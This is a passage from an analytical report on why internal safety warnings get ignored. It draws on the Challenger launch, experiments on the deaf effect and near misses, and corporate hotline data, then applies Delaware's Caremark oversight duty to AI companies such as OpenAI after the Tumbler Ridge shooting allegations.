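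A rule on joint temperature would also have helped, but NASA's list of required launch conditions did not include one. A few hours before the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster and about 25°F on the left. The team did not report this because the list had no limit for surface temperature. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if that limit had been on the list.

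### What carries over to AI companies

Investigators studied these five warnings because people died. Before Challenger, six flights had gone ahead under the same waived constraint and returned safely. An engineer who had opposed all six would have looked wrong each time, and no commission would have asked about his reasons. Mulloy pointed out that NASA's managers also dealt with many other problems that never reached Aldrich. Most of those decisions apparently did no harm.

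The physical evidence was also unusually good. After each flight, engineers could take a booster apart and measure the damage to its O-rings in thousandths of an inch. An expert could take two Cobalt switches apart and find the change that had puzzled GM's investigators. A reviewer at an AI company who reads a user's messages about a shooting has nothing comparable to measure, and the company may never find out whether the threat was real.

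Warnings about misuse are therefore even easier to dismiss than engineering warnings when the person raising them must prove danger, rather than the company having to prove safety. Boisjoly could not quantify his fear, although he had data from 24 flights that would have supported it. Even a reviewer who is right will almost never be able to prove that a particular user will attack someone.

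## Experiments and hotline data on why warnings fail

Experiments can test whether a particular detail changes how people respond to a warning. Researchers give many people the same warning about an invented project, change one detail for some of them at random, and compare how willing each group is to go ahead anyway. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. Accident inquiries can't isolate a cause this way, because nobody can rerun an event like the night before the Challenger launch with a different engineer on the phone. The experiments' weakness is that nobody's job or life depends on what a volunteer decides in a classroom.

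### The deaf effect

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who study software projects, interviewed auditors who had reported that a project was in trouble, only for managers to ignore or even fire them. Keil and Robey called this the "deaf effect". *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) defines it as managers' failure to hear, respond to or accept a report of problems and change a failing course of action. The term covers more than overrides, because it includes managers who never take in a warning and so make no decision about it.

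In an early experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006), participants played a decision-maker who receives bad news about a project from an auditor. They found the report more relevant when the auditor seemed credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The gender of the person reporting also affected how relevant they found the report, although gender gives a manager no information about the project.

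In his next experiment, Cuellar told 105 undergraduates that they led a project, that management was pressing them to put its system into use, and that someone had just reported serious problems with it. They could launch the system or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether doing so was part of their job. Both factors affected how relevant the students found the report, and so whether they were willing to hold the system back.

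Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, reached the same conclusion about credibility and job role. They also found that men saw less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the report. The design is so similar to Cuellar's that both papers may describe the same experiment, so counting them as two independent results would be unwise. The finding about job role may help explain Shane Jones's experience at Microsoft, where the people who received his report told him it was outside their remit.

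In two experiments reported in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) found that people were less willing to continue a project when the warning came from someone they saw as a partner rather than an opponent. This difference shrank when the researchers described the choices in terms of losses instead of gains. If AI executives think of a delay as losing their lead over a competitor, even a safety team they see as a partner may find it harder to persuade them.

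*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* gives more detailed figures for a similar experiment. Accounting students at a Belgian university imagined running a prestigious software project at an insurance company. The project could make the company the first to offer customers a new service. An internal auditor told the students that the project had serious problems and should change direction. Some students read that the auditor had a long history of helping project teams, and others that he was "an OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED". The researchers also varied whether the executive board backed its auditors and personally followed up on their recommendations.

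Of the 93 students, 78 gave usable answers. Whether Mr. Johnson was a partner or an opponent explained about 16% of the variation in their willingness to continue (a regression coefficient of −0.41), a large effect for a few sentences of text. The board's backing made no difference overall. It helped when Mr. Johnson was an opponent but seemed to backfire when he was a partner, perhaps because a colleague with the board's support seems to be there to police the others. That last result only just reached statistical significance and is too weak to justify changing a company's policy.

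The students who ignored Mr. Johnson may have been acting reasonably, because it makes sense to discount warnings from an auditor known for trying to embarrass project owners. But he might still have been right about the project, and they had no way to check. The description of him was much blunter than anything a real manager would read about a colleague, so the effect is probably smaller in an office.

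In a real company, warnings can also change how a manager sees the person who gives them. If a tester objects to three launches in a row, her manager may start to see her as an opponent and take her fourth objection less seriously.

In *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) combined three experiments with a case study and found that decision-makers tend to dismiss a bad report as irrelevant when they doubt the reporter's credibility and think the project is unlikely to fail. An illusion of control and a highly political workplace made this worse. Someone who already thinks a launch is safe is therefore less likely to listen to a warning that it isn't.

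### Near misses

People can become convinced that a launch is safe after getting away with a dangerous one. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In the first study in their 2008 paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and both significantly better than the one who failed.

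Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, everyone read data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option, because the risk felt lower to them.

Feeling safer after a release causes no disaster is sometimes reasonable. If an executive thinks a type of release is equally likely to be harmless or to have a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, one release without a disaster should lower her probability that it is the dangerous type from 50% to about 44%, and five should lower it to about 25%. But if she learns that only luck averted a disaster, she has learned that the danger is real, and her estimate should rise. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way and concluded that they felt less at risk without necessarily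 lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An executive could therefore give the same odds of failure as before a near miss and still take a bigger risk.

Later researchers looked at when and why this happens. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses with hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people underestimate the danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021), who was not part of the original team, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how often something generally happens and too much to the case at hand. Dolan (2019) reports research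 suggesting that pilots may learn the wrong lessons from close calls because they judge a decision by how it turned out.

Near misses don't always make companies complacent. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse during the gap in its bioweapon filters, but still raised its estimate of the earlier risk.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Warnings can fail before they reach a manager because people are reluctant to deliver bad news. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier experiments had allowed other explanations, such as participants wanting to make a good impression. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed theirs to show that people hesitate to share news simply because it is bad, even without any obvious reward or punishment for the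 messenger.

Psychologists have repeatedly found the effect since then, and *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) calls it robust. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) reports an experiment with 114 people that tested whether the effect comes from reluctance to share bad news, eagerness to share good news, or both. Either could cause trouble before a launch, because a chief executive would hear about good test results sooner than bad ones.

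*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment that tested the effect by "losing" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, people who found the postcards returned more of those with good news than of those with bad news, but only if the message was important. The finders had no contact with the recipients and had nothing to fear from these strangers, who would never know who had picked up the cards.

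*It's More Than Self-Presentation* also suggests that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. In that experiment, 309 people had good or bad news to pass on face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good, whichever channel they used, and the pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about how they would look. If the same is true in companies, anonymous reporting removes only some of the reasons for silence. An analyst might trust her manager and still put off telling him that the product he has worked on for a year is dangerous.

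In a long chain of command, even a slight reluctance to pass on warnings can block many of them. Suppose a warning has to pass through three people, each of whom passes on 80% of the warnings they receive. Only about half would reach the executive at the top. If she acts on 60% of those, about 31% of the original warnings have any effect. Persuading her to act on every warning she receives would raise this only to about 51%, because the rest never reach her.

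Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) applied the idea to software in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, arguing that runaway projects can get worse because staff don't want to pass on bad news. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* drew on research into silence across whole organizations, which had not yet been tested on IT projects.

### Records from company hotlines

Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million employee hotline reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Their data came from NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems. The reports covered topics such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety, but the researchers did not see names or the text of individual reports.

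Companies that used their hotlines more faced fewer lawsuits afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier version, gives the figures below for a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use. If use follows a bell curve, that is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose hotline use exceeds that of five-sixths of companies.

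| Period | Material lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Over three years, a company with an active hotline would face about 93 lawsuits and pay about $8 million in settlements, if it would otherwise have faced 100 and paid $10 million. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that active hotlines were associated with more complaints to regulators, which should reassure executives who worry that encouraging internal reports will lead to external ones.

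These are correlations, because nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random. Older and more profitable companies tend to use them more, while companies with weaker corporate governance or accounting patterns that can indicate manipulated earnings use them less. An honest, competent chief executive might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports prevented nothing. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but honesty is much harder to measure. Causation could also run the other way, if companies that expect to be sued discourage employees from putting complaints in writing.

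Companies with more wrongdoing should get more internal reports and more lawsuits, a likely bias that would make hotlines look harmful. Stubben and Welch instead found fewer lawsuits at companies with more reports, so the benefit may be larger than their figures suggest. They think internal reports let managers deal with problems early, which is plausible, but they can't tell from their data how much of the difference this explains.

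Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* defines "active use" as more employees reporting, employees giving more information, and managers following up more often. A company whose staff send in hundreds of warnings that managers never read would therefore score well on only part of the measure. The study is better evidence for encouraging reports and following them up than for collecting them.

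NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* describes executives who told the researchers that their goal was to have no reports. According to the article, a company can achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits from making this point, but it is right. If an AI company announces that its staff raised no safety concerns in a year, that should not reassure us unless we know it was easy to raise one.

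### How far the results apply to an AI release

The Belgian students were 22.6 years old on average, had about three months of work experience, and took part during the last 20 minutes of a class. An executive who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has far more reason than they did to want a warning to be wrong, but also more to lose if it is right. The experiments can't show which would matter more.

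There is some evidence that professionals react in the same direction as students. Nuijten and colleagues got consistent results from students and practitioners, and Dillon and Tinsley's NASA participants were as forgiving of near misses as the students were. AI executives therefore probably also listen more to people they trust and relax too much after near misses. The size of these effects in a company is unknown.

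Software projects also differ from AI releases in who gets hurt. If the insurance company's new system fails, the company loses money and the manager may lose his job. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A manager might take a warning about such an attack more seriously because people could die, or less seriously because the company won't suffer most of the harm.

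The experiments also gave each participant one warning from one messenger, whereas executives hear from the same people for years and can learn who tends to be right. This should help good engineers, because everyone can usually see when a software project fails. Reviewers who warn about dangerous users have little chance to build a record of being right, because the company seldom learns whether a threat was real. Their credibility will depend mostly on their job titles and how well they get along with their managers.

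## What Delaware's duty of oversight requires of directors and officers

Many warnings never reach anyone with the power to act on them. Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a reason to prevent this. Shareholders who sue under it usually lose or settle, but the cases show fairly clearly what a board must do with a warning and how badly it can respond before a court intervenes.

### Why Delaware law matters to AI companies

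When shareholders sue a company's leaders, American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered the company, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but both are chartered in Delaware. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are also chartered there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery decides these cases without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals. Most Court of Chancery judges are called vice chancellors.

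An AI company can avoid Delaware's rules by incorporating elsewhere, as xAI did in Nevada in 2023. In Texas, which also competes for companies, statutes require courts to presume that directors acted in good faith, and shareholders must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Delaware judges also presume good faith, but they decide for themselves what it takes to overcome the presumption.

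### The two branches of the test

The duty of oversight is also called the Caremark duty, after Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the alleged conduct. In 1996, the Court of Chancery approved a settlement and said that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law, but that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show a lack of good faith.

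Ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty and held that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders usually try to prove a conscious failure by pointing to red flags that the board saw and ignored.

The facts of Stone resemble a missed referral. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, failed to report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a fraud, although federal law required banks to report them. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The bank's clear breach of its legal duty to report did not make its directors liable, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and nothing showed that the directors had ignored a red flag.

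Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* explains that Stone placed oversight under the duty of loyalty because a breach requires bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A director who skims a safety report and misses a warning has been careless, but one who reads the warning, understands that the company is breaking the law and tells the staff to stop sending such reports has probably acted in bad faith.

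### Blue Bell and the first Boeing suit

For more than a decade after Stone, shareholders rarely got past the first stage of an oversight suit. That changed with Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to tell it about problems. Managers had received bad test results that the board apparently never heard about.

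Pusey (2019), in *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*, quotes the Delaware Supreme Court's conclusion that the alleged facts supported a reasonable inference that Blue Bell's directors had "failed to implement any system" for monitoring food safety. The company had pointed out that it followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court answered that this didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Food safety was a mission-critical risk for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

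The ruling makes ignorance a poor defense. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never hear, but a shareholder can ask why they had no way of hearing it.

Boeing's shareholders relied on both branches after the two 737 MAX crashes. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against individual executives. According to Fortune (2021), she wrote that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up its own system for monitoring safety, and that it had "ignored the Lion Air Crash". That 2018 crash, the first of the two, was a very clear red flag.

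Boeing's directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. The company also created a board committee on aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

### What officers owe

Officers override warnings more often than directors do. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment, and of committing some himself. The court said an officer must gather information about his own area and report red flags to the chief executive or the board. An officer who deliberately hides a serious warning can therefore breach the duty even if every director is blameless.

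But the McDonald's ruling also protects executives who honestly decide to override a warning. Courts presume that directors and officers act loyally and in good faith when they decide how to respond to a red flag. If a safety executive reads a reviewer's recommendation, thinks it is wrong and rejects it, he has not breached the duty, even if someone dies as a result. To hold him liable, shareholders would have to show that he knew he was neglecting his responsibilities.

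They might instead accuse him of gross negligence. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies shield officers from some claims of carelessness, but not from those brought in derivative suits. Most suits against officers end, though, because the board normally decides whether to bring a claim that belongs to the company. Shareholders can bypass the board only by showing that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially, often because those directors would probably be liable themselves.

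Suppose a chief executive on a ten-member board suppressed a warning, and the other nine directors never heard of it. Shareholders can't sue him on the company's behalf unless several of the nine are too close to him to judge him fairly. The board could sue him, but it may decide that doing so would do more harm than good. The court dismissed the McDonald's case because the directors had tried to fix the company's culture.

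Some oversight claims against officers survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) covers a September 2025 ruling that let oversight claims proceed against both directors and officers of Teligent, a drug maker.

### Meta settles, and Blue Bell goes to trial

Facebook, now Meta, promised regulators in 2012 that it would get users' permission before sharing their data. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion for breaking that promise. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of letting the violations happen, and of agreeing to such a large fine partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

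The trial began on July 16, 2025, and ended with a settlement the next day. Hals, of Reuters, reported that the defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, although shareholders had once sought $8 billion. The settlement was about 2.4% of that sum. Insurers would pay it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta also agreed to monitor privacy more strictly and to make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems. The court approved the deal in April 2026.

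Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) noted that, when Meta settled, no shareholder had won at trial by proving a total lack of oversight. Blue Bell's shareholders may become the first, as their case, which the Delaware Supreme Court revived in 2019, went to trial before Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook in February and March 2026.

The trial produced evidence of an override. Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's former quality control manager, started testing finished ice cream for pathogens after the US Army, a major customer, complained about high levels of coliform bacteria. These bacteria are usually harmless but can indicate poor sanitation. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports his testimony that the company found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products.

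Blue Bell's leaders argued that management saw no connection between coliform bacteria and listeria. Cook said this was "extraordinarily difficult to reconcile" with the decision to start testing for pathogens, according to KWHI's *JUDGE CHALLENGES BLUE BELL'S DEFENSE IN SHAREHOLDER LAWSUIT* (2026).

Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, described a board that met monthly, kept detailed minutes and had an "open door" to management (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) covers the closing arguments on July 28, when Cook asked whether a system of "loose, unwritten expectations" that let managers decide what to report could satisfy the duty. The directors' lawyer, James Yoch, answered that food safety information did reach the board, though perhaps not the Army's complaints.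 He added that even if the board's oversight had failed completely, Cook could hold the directors liable only if he found that they knew they weren't doing their duty.

If Cook accepts Yoch's argument, directors who sincerely thought an informal system was good enough would escape liability, however poor the system was. Cook could instead infer bad faith from the gaps in the system, since people who run a food company almost certainly know that contaminated food kills. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published just after the testimony ended, still concluded that the directors would probably win.

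Marchand's estate, which took over the suit after he died in 2022, puts Blue Bell's losses at $346 million. Blue Bell had little insurance for its directors and officers, so they might have to pay a judgment themselves. In mid-August 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Cook might rule later that year.

### The suit over Boeing's door plug

Boeing's reformed safety system was also tested in court. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets, then closed the plug without putting the bolts back, inspecting the work, or recording the removal.

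Shareholders sued again, and on August 13, 2026, Zurn (2026) dismissed their case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The shareholders had listed 95 pages of reports to the board about Boeing's manufacturing problems and called nearly all of them red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and she largely agreed. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, and the need to act must be "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty".

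Most of the reports failed for one of three reasons. Some described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic. Others mentioned letters from the aviation regulator but not their subject, so the directors could not have known that any concerned missing removal records. Many covered problems unrelated to the accident, such as debris left inside aircraft.

Stamping was probably the hardest issue to decide. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they finished a required step, and the board knew that some stamps were wrong. A 2023 report said that the rate of bad stamps had stayed steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". A skeptical director might have thought two years without progress was a good reason to step in. Zurn pointed out that management had investigated the causes, added training and kept reporting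 to the board. She saw the problem as a continuing risk that people were working on, and held that a failed attempt to fix a problem is very different from a decision to ignore it.

The ruling removes an incentive for directors to ask for fewer reports, which a cautious lawyer might advise if every report could become evidence against them. But it also shows that the duty demands little of a board that is receiving reports. Directors can receive bad news for years, watch the fixes fail and keep production targets in place, as long as someone is trying to fix the problems and nobody is knowingly breaking the law.

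### Board records and who can see them

Boeing won largely because its records showed that directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting and that the safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Jim Beha, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told Bloomberg Law that all the evidence Zurn highlighted came from internal documents the shareholders had demanded. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks and to keep records made at the time.

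Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, inspect some company records before they sue. The state narrowed this right in 2025, and shareholders now mostly get formal documents such as board minutes and papers given to directors. They seldom get email, although a judge may order the company to produce more if it never kept proper minutes. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court was considering whether the 2025 legislation was constitutional.

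The narrower rule makes it harder for shareholders to expose an override below board level. If a reviewer at an AI company emails her manager that a user is dangerous and he closes the case, nothing about it will appear in the board's papers. Shareholders reading those papers couldn't tell whether no warning existed, managers kept it from the board, or the board wasn't monitoring the risk. To find out, they would probably have to rely on leaks or on email that becomes public through injured people's lawsuits.

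### Applying the test to AI companies

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Shareholders have begun to sue over AI in other courts. The D&O Diary's *AI Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes a derivative suit filed in a federal court in California against Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former leaders. The complaint centers on alleged copyright violations, not physical harm.

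AI models raise one new difficulty because, as Bongiorno and colleagues observe, they often work as black boxes, which makes it hard to monitor them or explain their behavior afterwards. A director can hardly be said to have ignored a red flag that nobody in the company could see. But this excuse is weak for misuse warnings such as the one before Tumbler Ridge, since staff had read the conversations in plain English.

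Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* argues that separate controls in different parts of a company are not enough and that the board needs a view of AI risk across the whole business. It adds that regulations in most other fields give directors a baseline for adequate oversight, while AI regulation is fragmented. Directors of an AI company therefore have more freedom to design their own system, but less assurance that a judge will accept it.

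### The Tumbler Ridge allegations under the two branches

Shareholders could argue that OpenAI's board had no system to monitor this kind of risk, but the argument isn't strong. ChatGPT is OpenAI's best-known product, so a judge might well treat violent misuse of it as mission-critical. But the board already had a safety committee when staff reviewed the shooter's account in June 2025, and OpenAI would say that this committee oversaw safety. Shareholders would answer that a committee that hears about new models does not necessarily hear about dangerous users.

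| | Blue Bell before 2015, as shareholders describe it | Boeing, 2022–24 | OpenAI, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for the main safety risk | None | Aerospace Safety Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| Regular discussion of that risk | None required | At every board meeting | Briefings on major releases |
| Reporting of serious incidents to directors | Left to managers | Within 24 hours or as soon as practicable | Not known for decisions about dangerous users |

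OpenAI's board has had trouble getting information before. Helen Toner, a former director, testified in May 2026 that the board learned from social media of ChatGPT's 2022 launch (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Her testimony is striking, but it is little evidence of how the reporting system worked in 2025, after most of the directors had changed. If managers still decided for themselves which user cases the directors heard about, Cook's question to Blue Bell would apply to OpenAI too.

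Even so, a court would probably find that OpenAI had some oversight system. Delaware gives directors wide discretion over how they monitor a company, and a safety committee that meets and receives reports is far from the utter failure that the no-system branch requires.

The other branch requires a red flag that the board saw. No public evidence shows that anyone told the board about the account before the shooting. The plaintiffs in the California cases allege that Sam Altman, who is a director as well as chief executive, approved the decision not to call the police. If that is true, one director knew about the account, but the others would not be liable for ignoring a warning they never received. Shareholders can bypass the board's right to decide whether to sue only if they show that at least half the directors could not make that decision impartially.

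The warning itself would be a better red flag than most of those in the Boeing case. The plaintiffs say investigators identified a credible threat of gun violence by a particular person, who then carried out a shooting. Zurn rejected reports that had too little to do with the accident, but a warning that a user might shoot people is directly related to the shooting that followed.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke any positive law. The families argue that the company had a duty to warn the police, and OpenAI denies that it did. If a judge agrees with the families in 2027, OpenAI may have to compensate them. But that would not prove that its leaders knowingly broke the law in 2025, when no court had said that such a duty existed.

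Without a clear legal duty, the decision looks like a business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that, "absent statutory or regulatory obligations", directors may decide how much effort to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders. That ruling concerned crimes against a company, and a judge might be less willing to defer to directors when a customer uses the company's product to prepare an attack on the public. But no Delaware court is known to have drawn that distinction.

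Bad faith is the hardest part to prove. The families allege that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing. That allegation would help them before a jury, but it creates a difficulty for shareholders suing in Delaware, because protecting the company's reputation is normally in the shareholders' interest. An executive who made a callous decision for the company's benefit did not act in bad faith toward it unless he knowingly broke the law or neglected his duty. OpenAI says its staff applied an existing threshold that took users' privacy into account, which would look even less like bad faith.

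An oversight suit over the June 2025 decision would also face technical obstacles. OpenAI's business was still a limited liability company then, and Delaware lets such companies reduce or remove fiduciary duties by contract. Delaware also generally requires a person who brings a derivative suit to have owned shares when the wrong took place, so an investor who buys OpenAI shares at a later listing could not sue over that decision. Such a suit would therefore probably fail, at least on what the public knows now.

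A second attack would be different because the directors have certainly heard about Tumbler Ridge by now. If they did nothing and another banned user committed a similar attack, shareholders could compare the first shooting to the Lion Air crash. OpenAI has already changed its referral criteria, which would help the directors, especially if the board's minutes show that they checked whether the new criteria worked.

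### How a safety statute strengthens a claim

Delaware courts treat legal risks much more strictly than business risks. Directors may decide that a danger is worth accepting, as long as they don't choose to break the law and treat the fine as a business expense. If a safety statute prohibits taking a risk, a decision to take it that courts would otherwise respect can become evidence of disloyalty.

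Suppose an AI company's board reads a memo saying that managers have declined to report 40 users whom reviewers considered dangerous. If no law requires a report, the directors can discuss the memo, agree with the managers and take no further action. If a statute requires the company to report such users within three days, and the memo says so, the directors have to act. Even if the fine is only $1 million, they can't defend inaction by saying that paying it was cheaper than complying.

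CLS Blue Sky Blog lists knowing violations of law as a form of bad faith separate from a failure of oversight. In 2011, the Court of Chancery found it reasonable to infer that the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine exploded in 2010 and killed 29 people, had knowingly run the company in violation of mine safety laws. Boeing's shareholders made this argument in 2026, claiming that the company's production targets were too ambitious to meet safely and legally. Zurn rejected it because they had not claimed that the targets broke any law, and because Boeing had delayed production increases when problems arose.

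A statute can make a difference when shareholders sue directors over customers' crimes. Federal law requires drug distributors to report suspicious orders, and shareholders of Cencora, a distributor, accused its directors of deliberately ignoring suspiciously large opioid shipments. The suit survived a motion to dismiss, and the defendants settled for $111 million, Bloomberg Law reports.

In the other suit, shareholders said that Meta's leaders had known for years that human traffickers and pedophiles were using Facebook and Instagram. According to Fortune (2024), Meta answered that it had suffered no "corporate trauma", the serious harm to the company itself that an oversight claim requires. Law360's *Chancery Pauses Meta Suit While Calif., Texas Cases Continue* reports that the court then paused the case. The pause did not defeat the suit, but the plaintiffs still face Meta's argument,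 which would be hard to make for a company that had already paid a large penalty. An AI company that faced only bad publicity over a user's crime could make the same argument.

The new AI statutes may help shareholders less than this suggests, because they mostly concern catastrophic risks. A statute about disasters with dozens of deaths may not cover a decision about one user with a gun. Where a statute does apply, it makes the company's duty clear, and a board that knowingly let the company violate it would face a serious risk of liability. But shareholders must still prove that the directors knew about the violation, and AmSouth's directors won even though their bank had broken a reporting law.

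### Public benefit corporations and the attorneys general

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. A board that delays a profitable model because testers think it is dangerous can therefore defend that decision by citing the public's interests as well as the company's long-term profits.

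Victims of an attack cannot sue under this balancing duty. Only shareholders can enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, the minimum is $10 billion in shares. Listing the company would lower that to $2 million, but a court would still accept almost any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. Ordinary oversight suits have no minimum shareholding.

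OpenAI's directors must meet stricter conditions, which the company accepted so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not oppose its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her terms in October 2025. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can attend all of the business's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement with the company.

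If these conditions had been in force in June 2025, they would have made the Tumbler Ridge allegations more serious. If the directors had kept quiet about a dangerous user to protect a stock market listing, they would have been weighing an interest they had promised to ignore. But the conditions bind directors, and a manager several levels down can close a case without any director hearing of it. OpenAI could also dispute whether a decision on a single user counts as a safety and security issue.

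The attorneys general are also the most likely people to enforce the nonprofit's obligations, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought three claims on the nonprofit's behalf, but the judge dismissed them because Musk lacked standing, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). An attorney general can demand information and go to court, but she has many other duties and may not learn about an override until someone tells her.

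### Whom the duty protects

Critics can fairly object that the duty of oversight protects the company and its stockholders rather than the people the company harms. When Boeing's directors settled over crashes that killed 346 people, the $237.5 million went to Boeing. Zurn had acknowledged in 2021 that the passengers and their families were the primary victims, but wrote that corporate law also counts the company and its stockholders as victims. The money from the Meta settlement likewise went to Meta, not to the users whose data it had shared. The duty may not cover a danger to the public at all if that danger is unlikely to hurt the company.

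One reply is that victims have their own lawsuits, while the duty gives directors a personal reason to find out about dangers in time to act. Shareholders and the public often want the same thing, because a company whose product kills people usually loses money. Settlements can also change how a company is run. Boeing's safety committee and Meta's stronger protections for employees who report privacy problems both came out of shareholder suits.

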